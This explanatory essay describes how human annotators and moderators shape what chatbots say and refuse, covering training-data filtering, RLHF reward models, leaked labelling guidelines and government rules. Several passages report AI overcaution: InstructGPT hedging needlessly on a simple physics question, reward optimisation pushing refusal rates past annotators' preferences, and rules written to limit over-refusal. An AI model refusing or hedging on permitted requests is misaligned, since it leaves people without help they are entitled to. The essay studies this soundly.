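# How content moderators and data annotators shape what language models say and refuse

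## How human judgements teach a model what to say and what to refuse

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Predicting text well doesn't determine whether a chatbot should tell a crude joke, explain how to pick a lock or take a side on abortion, and companies settle much of this by paying people to judge text. Annotators (companies also call them labelers, raters, tutors or taskers) label, rank, write or correct the text that companies use to train and test a model. Content moderators decide whether material may stay on a platform or reach its users. Both groups affect what a model says and which requests it refuses.

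Some people think annotators simply apply a company's rules. Others think annotators should use their own judgement, that the refusals they teach are a form of censorship, or that the main ethical question is the harm to the workers. These disputes are hard to follow without knowing where human judgement enters the making of a model and how it is used. Tracing a single request helps show this.

A chatbot asked for a joke about a minority group could decline, offer a mild joke about the group's cooking or long weddings, or produce one that rests on a degrading stereotype. People can influence which of these it does at six points, and the earliest may come years before the user types anything.

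### Moderated platforms and filtered text

When someone posts a joke of this sort on a forum and another user reports it, a moderator applies the platform's rules and leaves it up or takes it down. The moderator is thinking about one post and its readers, and probably not about language models, but posts are used to train those models. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer on data labelling, gives Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as a typical source of training text. If a moderator deletes a joke before the crawler collects the page, that copy never reaches the model.

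Pre-training, the first phase of building a model, uses this text without any labels. Software feeds the model a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later phases of training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush's governorship, a deadline in a gambling law and scraps of website metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. A base model that received the request for a joke might continue with one joke, or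 twenty, or the forum quarrel that followed them. Its training text contains people telling such jokes and people objecting to them, and learning to predict that text doesn't teach it to favour either.

Engineers can also clean the text before pre-training starts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a method from 2021. Researchers wrote a list of trigger phrases, used a language model to estimate how likely each phrase was given each document, and removed the documents that scored high. Models trained on the remaining text generated less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language. Engineers can also use a toxicity classifier, a program trained on human labels to score how offensive a text is. In both cases, a few people write the phrases or label the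 examples once, and software applies their judgements to far more pages than they could read.

### Example answers

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. In its simplest form, the text consists of prompts paired with good answers. The training uses the same arithmetic as pre-training to make the words of each good answer more probable after its prompt.

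For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It picked people who did well on a screening test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they could spot harmful outputs. The contractors then wrote answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. If a prompt asked for a joke about a minority, one contractor had to decide whether a good answer was a joke or a refusal.

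The guidance given to that person changed between training and evaluation. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, because doing otherwise required difficult design decisions that they left for later work. In the final evaluations, they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same joke could therefore have been rated well in training and badly in evaluation.

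Annotators now write fewer of these example answers. Lambert reports that stronger models produce better ones at scale than most human writers can, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. He also reports that academic studies find AI comparisons between answers work about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. The exact balance of human and AI comparisons used for their current models is unknown.

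### Preference comparisons and the reward model

It is usually easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out its simplest form in four steps:

1. Annotators rank several outputs for the same prompt.
2. Where more than one person judged the same outputs, the designers aggregate the judgements.
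3. The designers use the results to train a reward model, which can give any output a score.
4. Reinforcement learning tunes the language model towards outputs that score well.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and a full ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. For evaluation, they also answered yes-or-no questions about single outputs, including whether an output "denigrates a protected class". OpenAI had earlier asked whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped this broader question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, a bigoted joke does damage in a customer-service chat but is useful in a dataset for training a toxicity classifier.

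What a model learns from comparisons depends partly on which alternatives the designers show annotators. Nearly everyone will choose a mild joke over a degrading one, which moves the model towards mild jokes, but some of the same people will choose a polite refusal over the mild joke. Training also mostly loses how strongly annotators felt. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the training reduced it to a plain choice of one answer over the other, so someone who found a joke revolting counted for no more than someone who found it a bit flat.

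The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, since they judge under instructions, within a culture and often under time pressure. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. That figure covers all kinds of prompts, mostly requests to write or brainstorm something, so it doesn't directly measure agreement on ethnic jokes. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators who are told to follow a set of preferences do so or fall back on their own values. Annotators also sometimes use AI to make the judgements for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for doing this.

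**Aggregating and scoring.** Say 100 annotators compare a refusal, A, with the mild joke, B, and 70 prefer the refusal. A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into a single number, the reward. The usual way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

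Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. Solving the formula for the gap between them gives the logarithm of the odds. With 70 votes for A and 30 for B, $r_A - r_B = \ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, a 90 to 10 split gives about 2.2, and a 99 to 1 split gives about 4.6. Only the gap has meaning, so rewards of 5 and 4.15 are equivalent to rewards of 0.85 and 0.

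Training finds this gap by minimizing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If $p$ is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the refusal, the average penalty over the 100 votes is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$.

That holds if the designers keep all 100 votes. Suppose they instead take a majority vote and record only that the refusal won, discarding the 30 votes for the joke. The penalty becomes $-\ln p$, which keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. Other comparisons and the end of training will still stop the gap from growing forever.

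Even the full count loses information about how annotators differ, because the formula gives each answer one reward for everybody. A reward gap of 0.85 fits a group in which 30 people would always choose the joke and 70 never would, but it also fits a group in which all 100 waver and choose the joke three times in ten. A designer who cares about minorities among annotators would want to tell these groups apart, and can't do so from the reward gap.

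Nobody collects 100 votes on a single such pair for an ordinary training run. OpenAI's whole team of annotators for InstructGPT was about 40 people. The reward model learns from many similar pairs, each judged by few people, so the score gap it gives for any one pair is an estimate. The formula is still in everyday use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open set of human comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA and uses the formula to train reward models on top of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It also trains a newer type of reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

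**Tuning.** For the last step InstructGPT's developers needed prompts but no further labels, and used about 31,000. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A second term holds the model near its starting point. Leaving aside an optional extra that mixes in ordinary pre-training, the quantity to maximise, on average over prompts $x$ and answers $y$, is

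$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model during tuning, $\pi_0$ is the model after fine-tuning on examples, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Without the penalty the model could wander into odd text that happens to score well.

If the reward model scores refusals above mild jokes, tuning makes refusals more common for any request that it scores in a similar way, including requests about groups and topics that no annotator ever saw. Strong optimisation can push the refusal rate well past 70 per cent. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train directly on the same human comparisons without a separate reward model.

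### Classifiers and review after release

A finished chatbot often has other programs around it, such as safety classifiers that check requests or answers and can block them whatever the model would have done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the general-use form, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had broadly comparable test scores except where Fable's classifiers triggered, and there Fable did about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8. When a user's request is blocked, the cause may therefore be a classifier, in which case the block is little evidence of how annotators ranked the model's answers. The joke falls outside the areas that Anthropic names, so the model's own training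 would probably decide the response. A company that puts a toxicity classifier in front of its chatbot could block the joke there, based on labels from an entirely different group of workers.

After release, people also read what users and chatbots write to each other. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of generated responses, using guides that define an excellent one. The contractors don't see usernames, but some tasks include a summary of the user's earlier activity, sometimes with a likely location. This could matter a good deal for the joke, because a reviewer who can see that the user writes stand-up comedy, or belongs to the group in question, may well grade the same lines differently. Anthropic confirmed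 to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists feedback that users send through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so ordinary users are in effect doing unpaid annotation.

By this stage the distinction between moderators and annotators has blurred, though in principle their jobs differ. A moderator decides whether an existing item may stay. An annotator rates an item, or picks the best of several, to influence outputs that don't exist yet. The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images*, from September 2026, reports that contractors for Microsoft's Copilot had to determine which of several sexualised AI images of the comic-book character She-Hulk best fulfilled the user's prompt. A moderator would instead have decided whether any of them should reach a user.

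Many workers both moderate content and label data. InstructGPT's annotators made the same kinds of judgements as moderators when they flagged violent or sexual content. Project Lily's reviewers have instructions to escalate conversations that raise safety concerns, though OpenAI runs a separate safety review for users who may be planning to hurt someone. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic lists its outside workers' tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. In May 2024, 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi signed a letter to President Biden. According to Privacy International, they described labelling text and images for tools like ChatGPT and watching footage of murder and rape as parts of the same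 work.

### Two senses of "uncensored"

An uncensored output is text or an image that a model produces before, or without, safety training or filtering. Someone has to look at these outputs to give them low ratings. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation of the outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic, brought wide attention to this kind of labour.

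An uncensored model is a released model that has had little training to refuse, or whose refusal training someone has undone. Base models fit this definition, but people generally use the phrase to mean a chatbot that follows instructions and seldom declines. Having fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1 doesn't make Mythos 5.1 uncensored, because both are configurations of the same trained model and they differ in their safeguards.

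In the joke example, the uncensored output is the degrading version, which an annotator sees and ranks last so that users are less likely to see it. An uncensored model gives that version to anyone who asks. A complaint about uncensored material may be about the output or the model, and a change that helps the annotator might not affect users.

### What an annotator's judgement is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator might have, though the training steps are the same for each. As an extension of the designers, an annotator should answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule any answer they think wrong. As a source of evidence, an annotator informs the designers about a fact, such as whether a joke does harm, or about what a community finds offensive. As a holder of authority, an annotator belongs to a group that represents the public and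 so has some standing to decide how the system behaves, even where no correct answer exists. The 70 votes for refusing the joke mean something different in each case. If annotators extend the designers' judgement and the designers like the joke, the 70 are mistaken. If annotators are evidence of community opinion, the votes show that the community is split, and treating it as unanimous for refusal would misreport its opinion. If annotators hold authority, the 70 may have won a vote, and the designers owe the result some respect even if they would have told the joke.

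## The view that annotators apply the company's rules

People who hold this view see annotators as extensions of the designers, even if annotators have opinions of their own. They claim that a company could replace all its annotators and get much the same model if it kept its guidelines, but that rewriting the guidelines would change the model even with the same annotators. The evidence comes mostly from how companies choose and instruct annotators, and what happens to those who disagree.

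### How OpenAI chose its annotators

The 2022 InstructGPT paper is still one of the plainest statements of this view by people who built a model, though OpenAI has replaced that model many times since. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

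They also chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Candidates went through four checks:

1. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and outputs for sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often a candidate flagged the same ones.
2. Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
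3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed some nuance, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for 75 per cent agreement on flagging and on rankings, and a score of 6 on the written answers, but they treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. OpenAI included the self-assessment because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team that could together recognise offence to many kinds of people. Coyne counts this as a minor inconsistency. Annotators hired only to copy the researchers' judgement wouldn't need knowledge that the researchers lack, so OpenAI apparently also wanted them as a source of evidence.

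A cut-off of 75 per cent can change a pool of candidates a lot. In an invented example, half the candidates would give the researchers' answer 85 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent of the time. On a test of 20 items with a pass mark of 15, about 93 per cent of the first group would pass, and about 13 per cent of the second. The first group would then make up 88 per cent of the team, and another test of the same kind would raise its share to 98 per cent.

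It's less clear that screening had this effect at OpenAI. The company hired a separate group of annotators from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened team, and they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did. The instructions may have mattered more than the screening, or most prompts may just have asked for things like stories and lists of ideas, about which people from these vendors had similar tastes.

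The researchers also came fairly close to testing what happens when the annotators change. They split the screened team into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the left-out annotators' choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for annotators they had trained on. Swapping one part of the team for another therefore made little difference, although everyone had passed the same screening.

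One instruction may have affected how the finished model behaved. The researchers had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what you don't know, and InstructGPT then hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell. The researchers suspected that annotators had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. They didn't test this by changing the instruction and retraining the model, and they wrote that the effect of different instructions on a model's behaviour needed more study.

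In the same part of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their models to the preferences of annotators and customers as well as researchers. The annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the customers were those whose prompts the team used.

OpenAI now publishes many of its rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles that the company trains its models to follow, though OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use don't yet fully reflect them. OpenAI intended the first version, introduced in 2024, as guidance for researchers and annotators producing training data. One goal in the 2025 version is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Few annotators would probably give weight to that unless someone asked them to.

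### Surge AI's paired examples

Guidelines that Surge AI left in a public Google document give a better idea than general principles do of how far a company can go in deciding individual cases. Surge hires contractors to train models for clients including Google and OpenAI. Inc. reported in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) that the document was 83 pages long and that Surge had last updated it in July 2024.

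In the introduction, Surge told workers that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. It added that workers who kept marking answers as unsafe when they personally thought them fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This advice is slightly odd for people who are supposed to set their own views aside, because it asks them to use those views to check how they read the rules. It also gives them a reason to pass answers they think are fine, but no matching reason to fail answers they think are harmful.

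Much of the guidance came as pairs of similar requests:

| Subject | The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | An essay about gay people "all wanting to push the gay agenda on us" | "what's a good joke about gay people?", with a joke that isn't insulting |
| Break-ins | "how do I break into an office building?" | "how do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
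| Guns | Instructions for making a 3D-printed gun | How manufacturers make guns, what kinds there are and how they compare |

The essay request contains a hostile claim about a group, so a chatbot that complied would have to argue for that claim. The joke request contains no such claim, and Surge reasoned that the user might want inoffensive humour. It suggested a joke about straight French fries and gay French fries. Under this rule, a mild joke about a minority is the right answer and a refusal is a mistake. Annotators who would rather refuse might still think that chatbots should avoid jokes about minorities, but if they followed the rule, their labels wouldn't show it.

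The two questions about break-ins differ by only a few words, and a burglar could easily switch from one to the other, so the rule makes more sense as a limit on detail. Surge allowed a general explanation about avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances, which most people could have guessed, and the wording of the question roughly indicates how much more the user wants. Without the rule, an annotator might reasonably answer both questions or refuse both. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in Paris who studies digital labour, told Inc. that what counts as acceptable is a "very murky, gray zone", and that annotators have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous.

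The gun example also distinguishes describing an activity from helping someone do it. That distinction doesn't help with the jokes, which annotators judge by whether the answer insults anyone. Annotators therefore can't rely on a single principle and have to learn which test applies to each subject.

Some of Surge's other rulings leave annotators even less discretion. Chatbots may never give medical advice and should tell the user to consult a professional. Annotators should mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Le Bonniec attributes this to a faith in technological solutions. A more innocent explanation is that predicting an AI takeover doesn't endanger anyone, and the label only keeps the prediction out of the dangerous-content category. In either case, an annotator who worries about AI takeover can't record that in the label.

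Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old, that it was purely for internal research and that the examples were deliberately provocative. The claim about its age is hard to reconcile with the fact that it was updated in July 2024. The claim about research matters more, because Inc. didn't connect the rules with any particular client's chatbot. The rules show how closely a company can direct annotators, but not why ChatGPT or Claude refused a particular request.

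Vendors may write some of the rules that annotators apply. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, Surge reportedly also drew up a list of websites that workers helping to train Claude should use or avoid. Scale AI, a competitor, had left some of its own training material open to the public earlier in 2025. If a vendor writes part of the guidance, some of a model's values may come from people who work for neither the developer nor the public, and the developer may not have reviewed every line.

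### Ideology at xAI and slurs at Google

Politics is a harder test of this view, because annotators are more likely to disagree with the rules they have to apply. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* discusses documents that Business Insider obtained from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The company told its "AI tutors", the annotators who work on its chatbot Grok, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, xAI also told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism and socialism.

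xAI's documents also contained rules that sound neutral. Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and it shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. The company also told annotators to avoid racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. But somebody has to decide which debates have two sides worth hearing, and a tutor whose list of faults includes "woke ideology" has been given a strong hint. A tutor on the political left who follows the instruction will flag answers that they agree with. A tutor who had never thought of wokeness as a fault in an answer now has to look for it.

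Snoswell, who researches AI accountability, argues that manuals like this build the developer's values into the model, and that xAI differs from its competitors mainly in how publicly Musk states his values. He adds that developers can give such a manual to human reviewers or to AI systems. This strengthens the case that the values come from the manual, since a company can replace its annotators with AI raters and keep the same manual. He thinks the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, was probably a key factor in Grok's pro-Nazi posts of July 2025, so those posts aren't good evidence about what tutors taught Grok.

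GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employs people to rate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had sent these raters new guidelines in April. Under the new guidelines, repeating hate speech or sexually explicit material was not a safety violation if the user had supplied it. Rachel Sawyer, one of the raters, told the newspaper that the model previously couldn't use a racial slur at all, but could now repeat one only if the user had typed it first.

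There are good reasons for such a rule. Someone who receives an abusive message in a language they don't read may want Gemini to translate it, and a translation that leaves out the slur hides how bad the message was. But the rule as the Guardian described it doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has written an abusive message and wants it polished, since both supplied the slur. The rule change supports the view that annotators apply the company's rules, because the same rater looking at the same output would have marked a violation under the old rule and passed it under the new one.

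Google replied that its policies on hate speech hadn't changed, and pointed to an exception from December 2024. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate content that facilitates hate speech, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. Google wrote in its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that the update added no new policies and didn't change enforcement. This policy governs what users do, and Google has separate public guidelines for what Gemini should produce. Those guidelines rule out suggestions that protected groups are inferior, and add that context matters.

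None of these public rules settles whether Gemini may repeat a slur in a translation. Google could be right that its policy stayed the same and Sawyer right that the rule had changed, because the change was in guidelines users never saw. Anyone who wants to know what values a company is teaching its model would need to read those guidelines as well.

It is uncertain how far the new rule affected Gemini itself. In *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann quotes Google's statement that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is true, the rule could have affected Gemini indirectly, for example if Google used safety ratings to decide whether a version was ready for release. One rater said they had no idea how their work was being used.

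Companies also decide whether annotators may skip tasks they lack the knowledge to judge. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, Google gave GlobalLogic's workers a new directive to assess answers even when they lacked the expertise. A rater who thinks that only an oncologist should judge an answer about chemotherapy can't act on that belief if the company won't let them skip the task.

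### Rules that come from governments

Sometimes the company isn't free to choose the rule either. In China, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear and specific labelling rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels. The measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers annotation tools, labelling rules, annotators and the checking of their work.

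*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), an earlier document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed 31 risks that guidelines for safety labelling had to cover, including incitement to overthrow the state. A reviewer had to approve every safety label. Developers also had to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model passed if it refused at least 95 per cent of a sample of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of the others.

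Because of the 5 per cent limit, a developer couldn't pass by making its model decline everything sensitive. The questions that a model should answer included some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Like Surge, the Chinese authorities worried about annotators and models that refuse too much. They differ on what a model should refuse, and an annotator in China who thinks a forbidden political question deserves a frank answer has little chance of getting that view into the labels.

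The United States has acted less directly, through federal purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies should buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on carrying out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

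The order applies to purchases and doesn't set labelling rules. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to rewrite its guidelines, but it may not have to. The order allows ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, and vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing information such as system prompts and specifications. So its effect on annotators is much harder to trace than that of China's rules, which specify how companies should train and check annotators.

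This leaves open whether companies should have so much control. Coyne gives two arguments in favour. The first is that a company has a stake in how its chatbot talks to people, because this affects its reputation and perhaps its interest in free speech. The second is that control keeps the company responsible for what the chatbot does, whereas a company that defers to its annotators can blame them. But control by a small group of designers risks elitism and paternalism. Coyne would let designers decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and leave political controversies to annotators who represent the public. By that standard, rules like xAI's on ideology have the weakest justification, because reasonable people disagree about them and the designers have no special claim to be right.

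### How companies enforce their rules

The most direct way to enforce written rules is with gold labels, which are answers that the designers fix in advance. A company can mix items with gold labels into ordinary work, so that annotators don't know which answers it will check. If the gay joke from Surge's guidelines were one of these items, an annotator who preferred the refusal would be marked wrong. Coyne takes such checks as a clear sign that a company treats annotators as extensions of its designers. If annotators have that role, it also makes sense to remove those who diverge too much and to treat the remaining disagreement as noise.

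Companies don't always need to remove annotators to get labels that follow their rules. Annotators who want to keep the job can learn to predict the designers' answers, and their labels are the same whether they believe in a rule or only remember it. So evidence that annotators have strong and varied opinions doesn't refute the view that their labels follow the company's rules.

Meetings are a messier way to get consistent labels. Some of GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian that when two of them gave different answers, they had to meet and agree on one. One rater said the more domineering of the two pushed the other to change their answer. The recorded labels then match, but the agreed answer may reflect one rater's personality more than Google's written instructions.

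The best evidence on how this works inside annotation companies comes from fieldwork by Milagros Miceli. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies whose workers labelled images. They found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators strongly influenced how the annotators interpreted the images, whereas much earlier research had blamed biased labels on the annotators' own subjectivity. Clients imposed categories, some of them arbitrary, and people at the companies mostly took these for granted.

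Miceli and Julian Posada followed this with *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They found that the instructions reproduced the clients' view of the world, and that workers obeyed partly because they depended on the income and risked losing money if they acted on a disagreement. The software and the performance measures also limited which interpretations workers could enter.

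This strongly supports the view that guidelines matter more than annotators' values, but the 2020 fieldwork was about images, and neither study focused on people ranking a chatbot's answers. A client can more easily impose a list of objects to label in a street scene than a sense of which joke is in better taste.

### When the rules don't settle the case

The most serious objection to this view is that the rules are often too vague to apply. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT's annotators, who were instructed to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". "Harmless" could mean harmless according to OpenAI's policy, the annotator's own conscience or the standards of some community. Annotators will choose different meanings, perhaps without noticing, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of them. Coyne calls this fragmentation, and thinks it may partly explain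 why annotators often agree so little.

The full instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations contained definitions, examples and a rule for trade-offs. Annotators were usually supposed to put harmlessness and truthfulness before helpfulness. But they were supposed to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical advice or a loan application.

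This rule doesn't settle what to do with the mild joke about a minority's cooking. The joke is much more helpful than a refusal to someone who wants a joke, and the stakes are low. The choice then depends on whether the joke is only slightly less harmless, and the researchers gave annotators no way to measure that. For borderline cases, they suggested that annotators ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They ended by telling annotators to use their best judgement, so even with the company's written rules, the decision in these cases was left to the annotator.

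A new rule may settle only the kind of case it was written for, which weakens the defence that companies add rules as cases come up. Annotators who have read Surge's ruling on gay jokes don't need to think about what "slightly" means for those jokes, but the ruling doesn't obviously extend to jokes about Catholics or about a politician who died yesterday. Futurism called the attempt to anticipate every topic Sisyphean, and pointed out that even a ban on encouraging anything illegal is vague, because laws differ between countries.

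Annotators could also ask OpenAI's researchers in a chat room to decide cases that the instructions had missed, but only if they realised that a case was unclear. To save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. If the contractor who labelled the mild joke was confident, there was no second label to show that a colleague would have chosen differently, and the researchers had no reason to step in.

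The agreement rate of 72.6 per cent looks like evidence of fragmentation, but it's ambiguous. Suppose that every comparison has one answer that fits the company's rules, and that each annotator independently gives it with probability $q$. Ignoring ties, two annotators agree when both give that answer or both miss it:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726$$

This gives $q \approx 0.84$. The figure therefore fits a team whose members all aim at the same standard and meet it 84 per cent of the time, but it also fits a team whose members agree completely on easy comparisons and split according to their personal values on hard ones. We can't tell from the rate alone which kind of team produced it, and the two have very different implications for whose values the model learns.

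A company's designers may also disagree about what they prefer. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, roughly as often as InstructGPT's annotators did. Judging summaries is a different task from judging controversial requests, and some of the disagreement was probably due to carelessness or near-ties. But if designers disagree as much about controversial requests, their annotators have no single set of preferences to extend until somebody at the company picks an answer and writes it down.

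## The view that annotators should judge in their own right

People who hold this view think a company loses something when it trains annotators to answer as its designers would, but they disagree about what it loses. Some see annotators' judgements as evidence about harm that the designers may not have. Others see annotators as representatives of the public, whose verdict should bind the company. The two ideas often appear together, but they require different choices about whom to recruit, what to ask and how to count the answers.

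### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The year OpenAI described InstructGPT, Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" instead of trying to define the terms. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. A worker who asked for a joke about a minority in the harmlessness task had to decide which of two answers did more harm without a definition of harm.

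Anthropic also recruited differently. It invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It then reviewed the roughly 20 who had produced about 80 per cent of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It hired others through Upwork after similarly light checks. It banned a few people for very poor work, but nobody for disagreeing with the researchers.

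When the researchers later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two agreed about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. This is a bad result for a company that wants annotators to copy its designers' judgments, but an ambiguous one for a company that wants them to judge independently, because the workers may have noticed things the researchers missed or may have clicked carelessly. Carelessness probably played some part. The largest reward model, which was trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as you'd expect if random errors had partly cancelled out over many comparisons.

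Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a company that dismissed people for low agreement would have lost some of those who brought it the hardest cases.

The workers weren't entirely free to use their own judgement. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, that the AI should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and that it should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Researchers also discussed hard cases on Slack with about 30 regular workers. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgement with the researchers' own, though he accepts it may have been necessary.

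### What people exposed to a harm may know

Letting annotators use their own judgement only improves the labels if they know something worth adding. Standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know, gives one reason to think they do. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, apply a related idea from feminist philosophy to the training of language models. They point out that a racial slur is an obvious attack, whereas a remark that certain people don't belong in a community can look innocuous and still be hostile. Someone who has been the target of such remarks is more likely to notice the hostility. The same person might recognise the joke about long weddings as a familiar way of picking on their family, or might find the refusal more insulting if the chatbot readily jokes about everyone else.

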